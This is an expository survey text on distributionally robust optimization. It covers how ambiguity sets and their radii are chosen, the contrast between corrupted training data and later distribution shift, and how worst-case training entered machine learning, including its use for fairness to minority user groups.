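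Recent work tries to learn the distance from data. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) weights movement more heavily in some directions than in others, and adjusts those directions according to how well the resulting controller performs. It still gives a finite-sample guarantee. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lets the transport distance, the nominal distribution and the radius all vary with the circumstances of each decision. A learned distance may suit the task better, but the changes that the set covers are harder to describe plainly.

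Sometimes the data come from a different space, so no distance is available. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, give the example of a policymaker in a pandemic who needs to know who meets whom but has data only from a social network. They use the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which compares the distances within each space. Points in the two spaces are matched so that the distances between pairs agree as closely as possible, and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures the average mismatch that remains.

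In one example from Chen and colleagues, a decision-maker has 40 observations from a curve and must estimate probabilities on a bent copy of it. A Wasserstein ball around the transferred estimate can't include the true distribution, at a squared distance of 0.0340, without also including a misleading one at 0.0333 that leaves out part of the curve. The squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance from the original observations is at most 0.024 for the true distribution and at least 0.035 for the misleading one, so a suitable radius separates them. The Wasserstein ball fails only by a small margin, in an example built to show the problem. Optimizing over a Gromov–Wasserstein ball is also harder, because the distance depends on products of the unknown probabilities, and Chen and colleagues rely on a relaxation.

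Comparing only internal distances also discards information about location. If roadworks add 15 minutes to every journey, the differences between journey times stay the same, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is zero. A ball of any radius around the old distribution would therefore include the new one, but it would also include a distribution in which every journey takes 15 hours longer.

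## Corrupted training data and changed deployment data

The roadworks began after the commuter had recorded five journeys. Suppose instead that the traffic never changed, but the commuter misread the clock on the day of the 35-minute journey. People call protection against either problem "robustness", but the commuter should give the long journey extra weight if it is an early sign of worse traffic and no weight if it is a misreading.

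### Who moves first

The relevant distributions come in this order:

true distribution → observed distribution → training sample → *model fixed* → deployment distribution

Corruption makes the observed distribution differ from the true one, random sampling makes the sample differ from the observed distribution, and distribution shift makes the deployment distribution differ from the true one. Only the difference due to sampling shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

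Blanchet and colleagues use this timeline to explain why DRO and robust statistics lead to such different estimators. In a distribution shift, the data distribution changes after the modeller has fixed the model. The modeller can't respond, so the cautious choice is the model that performs best under the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. Finding that model is the min–max problem of DRO.

With corruption, nature moves first. The statistician sees the damaged data before choosing an estimate, and moving second is never a disadvantage, as the organiser of the fête found. Blanchet and colleagues conclude that the statistician can afford some optimism and try to undo the damage. They collect the distributions that might have existed before the corruption in a *rectification set* 𝓡, and choose the estimate and the distribution together to make the loss as low as possible:

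min over x of min over Q ∈ 𝓡 of E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)].

Some known estimators have this min–min form, such as the median when 𝓡 contains certain reweightings of the sample (whose weights need not sum to one). Blanchet and colleagues also give a case in which the min–min estimate of a mean is as accurate as any estimate can be, up to a constant factor. In that case, the clean data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and 𝓡 contains only distributions whose mean barely changes when one removes a small fraction of the probability.

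### One equation, two answers

Both problems fit the same equation:

observed = (1 − ε) · target + ε · rest.

Robust statistics and DRO can both treat the observed data as a mixture in which the target distribution makes up a fraction 1 − ε. In robust statistics, the target is the clean data and the rest is corrupted. In DRO, the target can be a future population that forms part of today's, and the rest are the people who will no longer be there. The analyst sees only the mixture in both cases, so the target could be any reweighting of the sample that multiplies no point's weight by more than 1/(1 − ε). These reweightings form the ambiguity set behind CVaR at level 1 − ε.

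Suppose a model has losses of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 12 on ten data points, and ε is 0.1. The optimist assumes that the point with loss 12 is corrupted and averages the lowest nine losses, which gives a *trimmed mean* of 2. The pessimist assumes that one of the easy cases will disappear at deployment and averages the highest nine, which gives a CVaR of 3.22. The ordinary average is 3. If a second model has a loss of 3.1 on every point, the optimist prefers the first model and the pessimist prefers the second.

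Corruption doesn't always produce outliers to discard, though. In *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, Chao and Dobriban (2023) consider data in which every reading may be slightly off, as when hospitals use different equipment to photograph tissue samples. They measure the disturbance by a transport distance of order 2 and limit its size. For normal data, they prove that the sample mean is exactly minimax under squared error, however large the limit. If a faulty scale adds 2 grams to every weight, no reading stands out, and no way of averaging the readings removes the error.

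### Does moving second justify optimism?

The argument's weakest step is from "nature moves first" to "assume the best." Moving second helps only if the data are enough to work out what the opponent did. Huber also based his theory on a min–max problem, yet it led him to limit the influence of outliers.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) object in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that the min–min problem is "antithetical to a robust formulation". Its supporters justify it by its resemblance to estimators already known to be robust, instead of deriving it from protection against an opponent. The optimality result for means partly answers this objection, but it covers only one problem and depends on a carefully restricted 𝓡.

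Chan and colleagues start from a guarantee instead. An opponent moves up to a fraction α of the true distribution's probability anywhere, and the analyst then draws n readings from the result. The analyst wants a set of candidate distributions that misses the true one with a probability that shrinks faster than e^(−rn). A candidate belongs in the set if the opponent could have turned it into some distribution Q that plausibly produced the sample, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sample from Q is at most r. Chan and colleagues prove that any set with the guarantee must contain this one, provided it varies continuously with the data. (For continuous data, this smallest set needs a slight enlargement to meet the guarantee itself.)

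The set depends on what the analyst assumes about the true distribution. If the true distribution could be anything, the set includes candidates that put probability α on a single disastrous outcome. The worst-case expected loss is then infinite unless the loss has an upper limit, and even with a limit, the worst case gives extra weight to the largest losses.

Now suppose the analyst knows that the true distribution is normal, with a known spread and an unknown centre. A normal distribution has no distant lump of probability, so the analyst can attribute any such lump in the data to the opponent. Chan and colleagues prove that the shortest fixed-width interval with the guarantee is centred on a version of Huber's estimator. This estimator is the mean when α is zero and the median when r is zero.

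The same worst-case reasoning can therefore emphasise outliers or discount them. Chan and colleagues argue that DRO is conservative because it usually assumes no shape for the distribution. But an assumed shape has to be right, and assuming one generally makes their smallest set too hard to compute.

Even when the assumption is correct, no interval of finite width can achieve an r above 0.51 with 10% corruption, because the chance that half the sample is corrupt shrinks like e^(−0.51n). If the sample is split evenly between two distant clusters, there is no way to tell from the data which cluster is genuine.

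### Bad data and a changing population

A data set can contain errors and also come from a population that later changes. DRO then amplifies the errors, as the divergence balls did with a recording error. If some training images are mislabelled, a model that has learned the right rule has its highest losses on those images. DRO gives them extra weight, which pushes the model towards reproducing the wrong labels.

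In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that DRO performed poorly and was very unstable on large, real data sets. To check whether outliers were responsible, they tested it on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. DRO became more stable when they removed apparent outliers, and the instability returned when they flipped some of the labels.

Their remedy discards the fraction ε of examples with the largest losses, then applies DRO to the rest. For the ten losses above, discarding the loss of 12 lowers the average over the worst third from 5.7 to 3. In practice, the algorithm sorts the losses in each training batch, drops the largest and takes a gradient step on the worst-case loss of the rest. Zhai and colleagues reported that this made DRO more accurate and more stable. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a method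 that does not optimize for the strict worst case but still tends to overemphasise outliers.

Filtering by loss can fail because the losses come from a model that the outliers have already influenced. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, show this for estimating a mean. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every point from a standard normal distribution lies about 100 units from the centre. Suppose an opponent puts 5% of the data at a single spot, also 100 units from the centre. The ordinary mean then moves 5 units towards that spot. The bad points are 95 units from this mean, and the good ones are slightly more than 100. DORO's algorithm therefore discards good points and keeps the bad ones, and its next estimate is about 5.3 units from the centre. The filtering algorithms for robust means would detect the problem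 because the variance in the direction of the bad points is about 476 instead of 1.

A few distant outliers can greatly distort a transport distance, so *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, by Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, measures it after ignoring a fraction ε of the probability. Li and colleagues object that this method protects against outliers in deployment, not in training. When the transport radius is zero, the worst case becomes a mixture of CVaR and the largest possible loss, so the method still emphasises bad training data even with no shift to guard against. For a more practical version, which also bounds the spread of the distributions considered, Li and colleagues show convergence to CVaR only as that bound goes to infinity.

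Li and colleagues' own method handles the two problems separately. In their model, an opponent inspects the clean training data and replaces a fraction ε of it. Later, the population shifts by a transport distance of up to ρ from the clean distribution. For suitable linear models, the worst shift in the inputs adds a penalty of ρζ‖w‖ to the clean expected loss, as in the regression with four points. Here w contains the model's weights and ζ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction. The algorithm minimizes this sum using corrupted data by replacing an average of the inputs, which it needs at every step, with a robust mean.

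With roughly d/ε examples in d dimensions, the resulting model's worst-case loss is within O(σζ‖w*‖√ε) of the lowest possible. Here w* is the vector of best weights, and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the inputs in any direction. The square root arises because outliers can shift the mean without adding enough variance to be detected by an analyst who knows only σ. If a fraction ε of the points lies σ/√ε from the mean, those points add only about σ² to the variance but move the mean by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. For 1% corruption, this shift is a tenth of a standard deviation.

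The problem reduces to learning from corrupted data when ρ is zero and to ordinary DRO when ε is zero. Li and colleagues regard these as basic checks that many earlier combinations fail. But their proof requires a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks, for which people most often want such protection.

### A rare illness or a clerical error

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with a high reading on a blood test, of whom 990 are recorded as healthy and 10 as ill. A clerk may have entered those 10 diagnoses wrongly, or the 10 patients may have had a rare inherited disease. The hospital wants a model that gives the probability of illness after a high reading, and it measures the model's error by log loss.

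| Method | Predicted chance of illness |
|---|---|
| Discard the worst 1% of losses | 0% |
| Ordinary average (ERM) | 1% |
| CVaR at level 1% | 50% |

If the clerk made mistakes, the first answer is right and the third alarms a thousand healthy people. If the disease is real, the first answer misses everyone who has it. The records are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the records must give the same answer. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because a steady 1% error rate looks just like a disease that affects 1% of patients.

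DORO's experiments came close to this situation. The smallest group in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, makes up about 0.8% of the data, and Zhai and colleagues set ε between 0.5% and 1%. At the upper end of that range, the filter could in principle discard the entire group. Li and colleagues' guarantee wouldn't rule out a similar failure, because it concerns an average loss, to which a group of 1% contributes very little.

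Chan and colleagues point out that, in general, nobody can tell a planted outlier from a genuine observation without assumptions about the true distribution. The hospital could assume that no such disease exists, but then it would be treating the ten cases as errors because of that assumption rather than the data. Even if the disease is real, the records don't show whether it will become more common among future patients, and only an increase would justify giving the ten cases extra weight. The hospital can at least find out whether the disease is real by examining the ten patients again, which would expose a clerical error or confirm an inherited disease.

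## Choosing the size of the set

Under CVaR at a level of 1%, the hospital's model predicted a 50% chance of illness. At a level of 50%, the opponent could at most double the share of ill patients, and the model would have predicted 2%. The size of an ambiguity set, which the user has to choose, can therefore matter as much as its shape.

### Sampling error and future change

A radius can cover the gap between the sample and the distribution that produced it, in which case it should shrink as data accumulate. It can also cover the gap between that distribution and a later one, about which the sample contains no information. Blanchet and colleagues observe that the choice in the second case depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept, and is "not purely a statistical problem".

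With a transport distance, if the true distribution is within ρ₁ of the sample and the future distribution is within ρ₂ of the true one, then the future distribution is within ρ₁ + ρ₂ of the sample. Collecting more data shrinks ρ₁ but not ρ₂.

Most of the theory is about sampling error or other random errors, because mathematics can say how large those are likely to be.

### Budgets and the chance of violation

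For the budget set, Bertsimas and Sim bound the probability that a constraint fails. Suppose it has n uncertain coefficients whose errors zⱼ are independent, symmetric around zero and between −1 and 1. If the planner protects against Γ of them taking their worst values, the probability of a violation is at most

e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

To see why, let d* be the smallest of the Γ largest dⱼ. A violation requires Σ dⱼzⱼ to exceed the sum of those Γ largest values. Rearranging and dividing by d* shows that a weighted sum of the zⱼ, with no weight above 1, must then exceed Γ. This sum has a standard deviation of at most √n, so a violation is at least Γ/√n standard deviations from the mean, and its probability falls off like the tail of a normal distribution.

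Bertsimas and Sim also give a sharper bound, which is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n) when n is large. The table shows the budget Γ needed under this bound to keep the probability of a violation below 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients | Budget Γ | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

With five coefficients the planner might as well use the box, but with 2,000 the budget set is far less conservative. (With 200 coefficients, the simpler bound would require a budget of 42.9.)

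These savings depend on the errors being independent. Suppose a constraint has 200 coefficients with equal dⱼ, and a common cause pushes every error to a fifth of its maximum. The errors then add up to 40, so a plan with no slack beyond a budget of 33.9 fails.

*When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) describes the budget set as one of the most popular in practice, with uses in inventory planning, electricity generation and vehicle routing. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that in some problems, raising the budget Γ beyond a certain threshold doesn't change the best plan.

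### Calibrating a divergence ball

Suppose a shop sorts daily demand into m categories and has n days of records. In large samples, 2n/φ″(1) times the divergence between the true probabilities and the observed frequencies follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of m − 1 squared standard normal variables. (There are m − 1 because the probabilities must sum to one, so the last follows from the others.) Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore use the radius

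ρ = φ″(1)·χ²/(2n),

where χ² is the 95th percentile of that distribution if the ball is to contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence.

For five categories, the percentile is 9.49. With 200 days of records and φ″(1) = 1, as for the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square balls, the radius is 9.49/400 ≈ 0.024. The worst-case mean is then 0.22 standard deviations of the loss above the sample mean, by the approximation for small balls. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 0.14 standard deviations on either side. With 50 categories, the worst-case mean would be about 0.58 standard deviations above the sample mean, even though the average loss is no harder to estimate.

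Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argues that this radius is too large because it is meant to cover all the probabilities, while the planner needs only a limit on the expected loss, which is a single number. Covering all the probabilities is sufficient for that limit but not necessary.

His argument uses Art Owen's 1988 *empirical likelihood* theorem. The theorem concerns the reweighting of the sample that has the smallest Burg divergence among those whose mean loss equals the true expected loss. In large samples, 2n times that divergence follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, however many categories there are. If the radius is at least as large as that divergence, the ball contains a distribution with the right mean, so the worst-case mean is at least the true expected loss.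 The 95th percentile is now 3.84, which gives a radius of 0.0096 for the shop and brings the margin back to 0.14 standard deviations.

Lam tested both radii on a newsvendor problem with a fixed order and 30 observations of demand, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. He checked how often the true expected loss fell between the lowest and highest expected losses in the ball, with a target of 95%. With the larger radius, this happened 99.6% of the time for five demand levels and 100% for ten or more. The smaller radius gave 94% to 96%.

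The result also holds for continuous demand, where a ball that only reweights the sample cannot contain the true distribution. The interval from such a ball still contained the true expected loss 94.5% of the time with 50 observations and 91.9% of the time with 20, so the rule slightly overstates coverage for small samples.

One degree of freedom is enough only if the planner fixes the decision before seeing the data. A planner who compares many decisions tends to choose one whose loss the sample understates, and so needs a limit that holds for all of them at once. Lam shows how to use the correlations between the losses of different decisions to compute the larger percentile this requires. The percentile is 5.0 for two decisions with uncorrelated losses and 7.8 for ten. The radius still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

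### Transport balls in many dimensions

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose the transport radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. The worst-case mean loss over the ball is then an upper confidence limit on the true expected loss for every decision. In high dimensions, the required radius shrinks slowly as the sample grows, because the typical transport distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from is of order n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d of at least 3.

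Suppose the data are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A sample of 1,000 points is at least 0.41 from the true distribution, wherever the points fall, because most of the cube is far from all of them. With a million points, the distance is still at least about 0.21. Halving the radius in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much data.

As with Lam's argument, a much smaller radius is enough if it only has to cover the risk. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of the ten coordinates, with weights whose squares sum to one. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so if points can move anywhere, the worst-case mean is the sample mean plus ρ. The loss has a standard deviation of 0.29, so with 1,000 points the sample mean is less than 0.015 below the true mean in 95% of samples. A radius of 0.015 is then enough, and the required radius shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any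 number of dimensions.

This calculation works for one decision chosen in advance. In 2023, Rui Gao extended the n^(−1/2) rate to whole classes of models, provided the classes are not too complex. He showed that, with high probability, the true risk of every model in the class is at most its worst-case mean plus a smaller remainder. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) studies the same question for sets in which the opponent can both move and reweight data points.

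Blanchet, Kang and Murthy reached the same rate earlier by covering the best model parameters instead of the risk. They choose the smallest radius for which, in 95% of samples, the ball contains some distribution whose best parameters are the true ones. In least squares, parameters are best for a distribution when the prediction error times each input averages zero. At the true parameters, the sample averages of these products differ from zero by order n^(−1/2), so moving the data by about that much is enough to correct them. This rule is a natural choice for estimating the parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that the worst-case mean is at least as large as the true risk.

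Blanchet and colleagues note that even when the radius shrinks at this rate, the robust estimate has the same large-sample variance as the ERM estimate plus a bias of order n^(−1/2), so its mean squared error is higher. They accept this as a valid criticism for anyone who judges an estimator only by its large-sample mean squared error, but they argue that other criteria, such as fairness, also matter.

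### The least conservative reliable method

The rules so far start with a type of ball and find a radius for it. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021) instead start with a required reliability and look for the least conservative method of any kind that achieves it. A method uses the observed frequencies of the outcomes to predict a cost for each decision, and the planner picks the decision with the lowest predicted cost. The planner is disappointed if the true expected cost is higher than predicted. If the prediction is the sample average, this happens about half the time for a fixed decision, even with a very large sample.

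Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), to first order in the exponent, whatever the true distribution. They prove that one method meets this requirement and never predicts a higher cost than any other method that does. It is DRO over the set

{P : Σ p̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ r}.

This is the Burg entropy ball, and its radius is simply the required rate r.

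The proof relies on Sanov's theorem, which states that if the true distribution is P, the probability of observing frequencies near p̂ falls like e^(−nD), where D is the sum in the formula above. The planner can ignore distributions with D above r because they so rarely produce such a sample. Those with D below r produce it often enough that any method predicting less than the expected cost under one of them would disappoint too often.

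Unlike the usual Kullback–Leibler ball, this set includes distributions with outcomes absent from the sample. The opponent can give these outcomes a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−r). With r = 0.02 and a sample of five losses (1, 1, 1, 1 and 6), the worst-case mean is 2.44 if no loss above 6 is possible. If a loss of 100 is also possible, the opponent can give it a probability of almost 2%, and the worst-case mean rises to 3.96.

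The theorem has several assumptions:

- The observations are independent and come from the distribution that will determine the cost, so there is no shift.
- The planner knows the full list of possible outcomes, which is finite.
- The predicted cost is a continuous function of the observed frequencies.

Van Parys and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for continuous outcomes in a bounded region. The DRO method is still at least as good as every method that meets the requirement, but to prove that its chosen decision meets the requirement, they had to add an arbitrarily small amount to the predicted cost.

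"Least conservative" refers to the predicted cost, so the theorem doesn't show that the chosen decision has the lowest true cost. The theorem's requirement also keeps r fixed, so the ball never shrinks and the prediction stays too high even with unlimited data. Most planners would be content with a fixed reliability, such as 95%, which allows the radius to shrink like 1/n. The guarantee for finite samples is also loose. It limits the probability of disappointment to (n + 1)^m e^(−rn) for m outcomes, so a shop with five categories and 200 days of records would need a radius of 0.148, about six times the radius from Ben-Tal and colleagues' rule, to bring this limit down to 5%.

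### Why cross-validation favours a small radius

Many analysts choose the radius by *cross-validation* rather than from theory. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine with each candidate radius, and measure the average loss on the tenth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and choose the radius with the lowest average loss. The procedure works for any ambiguity set and is a reasonable way to limit overfitting.

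Held-out data are a poor guide to preparing for a shift, because they come from the same distribution as the training data. With a transport radius of 15 minutes and no journey longer than an hour, the commuter's robust choice was to leave 36 minutes and 40 seconds ahead, compared with 25 minutes for a radius of zero.

| Journeys used for the comparison | Radius 0 | Radius 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the five recorded | **6.0** | 11.7 |
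| After the roadworks begin | 30.0 | **8.7** |

As more journeys like the first five are added, the radius selected by validation tends towards zero. On such data, robustness can help only by reducing the effect of sampling error. This benefit disappears as the sample grows, but the drawback of preparing for longer journeys remains.

Validating only on average performance can lead to too small a radius, even when there is no shift. In Gotoh and colleagues' portfolio problem, an analyst who maximized the average would have chosen no robustness at all and missed a large reduction in variance for a tiny loss of utility. They recommend estimating both the mean and the variance by resampling, then choosing a point on the trade-off between them. They also warn that using a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, regardless of the data and the objective can be very conservative.

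### Evidence about future shifts

A radius chosen for sampling error gives almost no protection against a shift. The shop's chi-square radius of 0.024 protects only groups that make up at least 95.5% of the data. With ten times as many records, the radius chosen this way would protect only groups that make up at least 99.5%. Protecting every group that makes up 20% or more would require a radius of 2, about 84 times as large as the shop's.

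An analyst with several years of data can set the radius from past shifts by measuring the distance between each year's data and the next year's, and using the largest. If past and future shifts are equally likely to occur in any order, the next one exceeds the largest of k earlier ones with probability 1/(k + 1). With nine past shifts, there is therefore a 10% chance that the next is larger. The distances need a correction for sampling error, since even two samples from the same distribution differ. The analyst can estimate this error by splitting one year's data at random and measuring the distance between the halves. The analyst can also use the yearly data for a better form of validation, training on earlier years and testing on a later one.

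Experts can sometimes supply a limit. If engineers expect the roadworks to add at most 15 minutes to every journey, a transport radius of 15 is just large enough. But the ball of that radius also contains many changes the engineers have ruled out, such as some journeys taking an hour while others get shorter. The best guarantee over the whole ball is an average loss of at most 30.7. The commuter can get a better guarantee by also restricting the form of the shift. If the set contains only distributions in which every journey takes the same extra time, between 0 and 15 minutes, the robust choice is to leave 35 minutes ahead, and the average loss is at most 10.

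Current information can also change which shifts the set allows. Blanchet and colleagues describe a portfolio method that uses *implied volatility*, the amount of future price variation that traders expect, as inferred from option prices. When the opponent moves returns with high implied volatility, the method counts the move less toward the set's radius. If implied volatility is twice the average, for example, a given move counts half as much. The overall radius still has to come from elsewhere.

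A few observations from the new conditions are even more useful. For linear regression, Blanchet and colleagues describe a method that considers only distributions close to both the old sample and a small new one. The old data make up for the new sample's small size, and the new data rule out shifts in the wrong direction. This requires two radii, so the method computes models for many pairs and combines their predictions.

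## How distributionally robust optimization entered machine learning

Most of the theory behind these radii came from statistics and operations research. Machine learning researchers took up worst-case training between about 2009 and 2019. They first used it to explain existing methods, then to reduce sampling error, and later to protect groups of people for whom a model performs poorly.

### Does the model need protection?

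Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor, who came to machine learning from optimization, proved that the lasso and the support vector machine already guard against an opponent who moves the data. Their proofs gave those methods a new justification but didn't change which models an analyst would train.

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, used an opponent to find out whether a model needs protection at all. Like Liu and Ziebart in the same year, they studied covariate shift, but their opponent reweights the inputs instead of choosing the labels:

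min over θ of max over w of (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here θ denotes the model's parameters. The weights must average 1, and w is a sum of simple functions with bounded coefficients. Each function can be a smooth bump around one data point or mark a group, such as women or an age range. The objective and constraints are linear in the coefficients, so the opponent's best reply is the solution to a linear program.

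Reweighting helps only if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the model is a straight line. Least squares gives y = 2x − 1/3, which is off by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. If the model will be used only on inputs 0 and 1, it would be better to ignore the third point, because the line y = x fits the other two exactly. A model with a squared term fits all three points whatever their weights.

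Wen and colleagues call a model *dominant* if no other model has a lower loss under any allowed reweighting. They prove that if a dominant model exists, ordinary training also finds one. The ordinary model's loss minus the dominant model's loss is linear in the weights and never negative. It is zero when all the weights are equal, because ordinary training minimizes the equally weighted loss. If equal weights lie in the interior of the allowed set, the difference must then be zero across the whole set, so the ordinary model is also dominant.

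This gives a test, which an ordinary model fails if its worst-case loss is clearly higher than the robust model's. Failure means that no dominant model exists and that correcting for a shift may help. Linear models failed in three of eleven comparisons, one using data on liver disorders and two using data on cars' fuel consumption. Reweighting lowered the test loss in those three. Switching to a more flexible model removed the significant differences. A linear model of survival for 1,523 cancer patients passed, and reweighting brought no significant gain even when the training set was mostly men and the test set mostly women. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because a real difference can go undetected in a small data set.

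### Why small batches underestimate the worst case

Wen and colleagues' largest data set had 1,523 examples. Models can be trained on much larger ones with *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the model using a small random batch of examples at a time. This works for ERM because the mean loss in a random batch equals, on average, the mean loss over the whole sample, but the worst-case mean in a batch does not, on average, equal the worst-case mean over the whole sample.

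For the five losses used earlier (1, 1, 1, 1 and 6), the CVaR at a level of 20% is 6. The table shows its average when computed from random batches drawn with replacement.

| Batch size | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | Full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 2.00 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 5.44 | 6.00 |

Estimates of the worst-case loss from a batch are too low because the adversary can reweight only the examples in that batch and can't use high-loss examples outside it. With a batch of one, there is nothing to reweight, so the method reduces to empirical risk minimization (ERM).

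Duality turns the worst-case mean into an ordinary average with two extra unknowns, λ and η. But for a chi-square ball, each example contributes a term of roughly (ℓ − η)²/(2λ), so the gradients vary wildly as λ approaches zero. In their 2016 conference paper *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, Namkoong and Duchi report that stochastic gradient descent failed on this problem in extensive simulations, which the paper omits.

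They kept the game instead, with a *primal–dual* method that updates both the model and the opponent's weights pᵢ. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw one example i with probability pᵢ.
2. Adjust the model to lower the loss on that example.
3. Raise the example's weight according to ℓᵢ/pᵢ, and move the weights back into the ball if they have left it.

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how rarely the method draws some examples. For convex losses, the average of the models over all steps approaches the saddle point. For a chi-square ball, storing the weights in a search tree makes the third part take time proportional to log n instead of n.

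In one experiment, the task was to identify corporate news among 804,410 Reuters stories, each described by 47,236 features. Each step of ordinary gradient descent requires a pass through all 723,969 training stories, whereas the new method's search tree needs only about 20 levels. The new method quickly came within about 2% of the lowest worst-case loss, although gradient descent eventually did better.

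The experiments gave less support to the robust models themselves. In the reviews NIPS published (2016), one referee wrote that ERM "clearly outperforms" the robust solution in both error and loss in the submitted figures.

### When a small radius helps

Duchi and Namkoong's companion paper explains when robustness should reduce sampling error. A small chi-square ball penalizes the standard deviation of the loss, so it favours models whose good results are less likely to be luck. With high probability, the robust model's risk is at most

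min over θ of {risk + 2√(2ρ/n) × standard deviation} + Cρ/n,

where the radius is ρ/n and C is a constant. If the best model has little variation in its loss, its advantage over other models shows up quickly, and the excess risk can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

In their example, an observation X is 1 or −1 with equal probability and occasionally 0. The loss from a guess θ is |θ − X| − |X|, so guessing 0 always has a loss of zero. Suppose X is 0 with probability 1% and the sample has 10,000 observations. ERM guesses 1 or −1 whenever that value makes up more than half the sample, which happens about 32% of the time and gives an expected loss of 0.01. The robust method guesses 1 only if at least about 54% of the observations are 1, which practically never happens.

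The guarantee is much looser than this result, limiting the robust method's excess risk to 45(log n)/n, which is 0.041 here and falls below 1/√n only beyond about 330,000 observations. Duchi and Namkoong describe the example as specially constructed and note that no method can do much better than least squares when a linear model is correct and the noise is normal. In their classification experiments, the robust method improved results on rare classes and slightly worsened them on common ones.

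### Larger sets and larger data

The primal–dual method works well when the radius shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. With a fixed radius, the upper bound on the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to n, which removes its advantage over using all the data at every step.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Daniel Levy, Yair Carmon, John Duchi and Aaron Sidford, returned to small batches and bounded the bias they introduce. For CVaR at level α, the bias is at most of order 1/√(αn) for batches of size n, so the batch size needed depends on α and the required accuracy, but not on the size of the dataset. For a chi-square penalty, the bias shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/n.

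They also gave a method that matches the accuracy of a large batch while using fewer examples on average. It starts with a small batch and adds a random correction, which is the difference between the result from a larger batch and the average result from its two halves. The method chooses the larger batch's size at random, with each doubling half as likely as the one before, and gives rarer corrections proportionally more weight. On average, the result equals that of the largest batch, but the expected number of examples grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size.

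For convex losses, this method gets within ε of the lowest CVaR using about 1/(αε²) gradients, up to logarithmic factors. Using all N examples at each step requires about N/ε² gradients. For a chi-square ball of radius ρ, this method needs about ρ/ε³ gradients.

Levy and colleagues trained linear models on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The stochastic methods needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradients than full-sample methods. Simple batches worked better than the random corrections, which made the gradients noisier. The bias was negligible even with batches of 10.

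### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) used worst-case training for a different purpose, fairness to minority groups. They considered a service that regularly retrains its model on data from its users. Speech recognizers, for example, make more errors on minority accents. People with those accents are then more likely to stop using the service, so they provide less of the data for the next round, and the next model serves those who remain even worse.

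If group k has uₖ users and risk Rₖ in one round, the expected number in the next is

uₖ ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as their risk rises, and bₖ is the number of new users.

ERM can make this process unstable even when it starts out fair. Suppose the correct answers for two equally large groups are −1 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the retention rate is ν(R) = e^(−R). The ERM solution is the average, 0, so both groups have a risk of 1 and 37% of each group stays. If the second group becomes 1% larger and the first 1% smaller, the average moves to 0.01. This lowers the second group's risk by about 0.02 and raises its retention rate by about 2%, so about 3% more of its members stay than in the balanced case. Since those who stay make up only 37% of the group in the next round, the group is then about 1.1% larger than in the balanced case. The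 imbalance grows by about 10% per round, and the model's answer drifts towards that of the larger group.

The service could prevent this by minimizing the larger group risk, but it may not know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use a chi-square ball large enough to protect every group above a minimum size. In the example, a ball that protects every group of at least 20% has a worst-case mean equal to the larger of the two group risks. The robust answer is 0 as long as both groups remain above 20%, so retention stays equal and a 1% imbalance shrinks to 0.37% in the next round.

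The guarantee lasts only if every group stays above the minimum share. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that every group does so when the worst-case risk is low enough. Suppose at most 80% of any group stays each round, the ball protects any group that makes up at least 20% of users, and one group makes up 30% of new users. That group remains above 20% if at least 70% of its members stay each round. They concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice, since the service would have to know how retention depends on risk.

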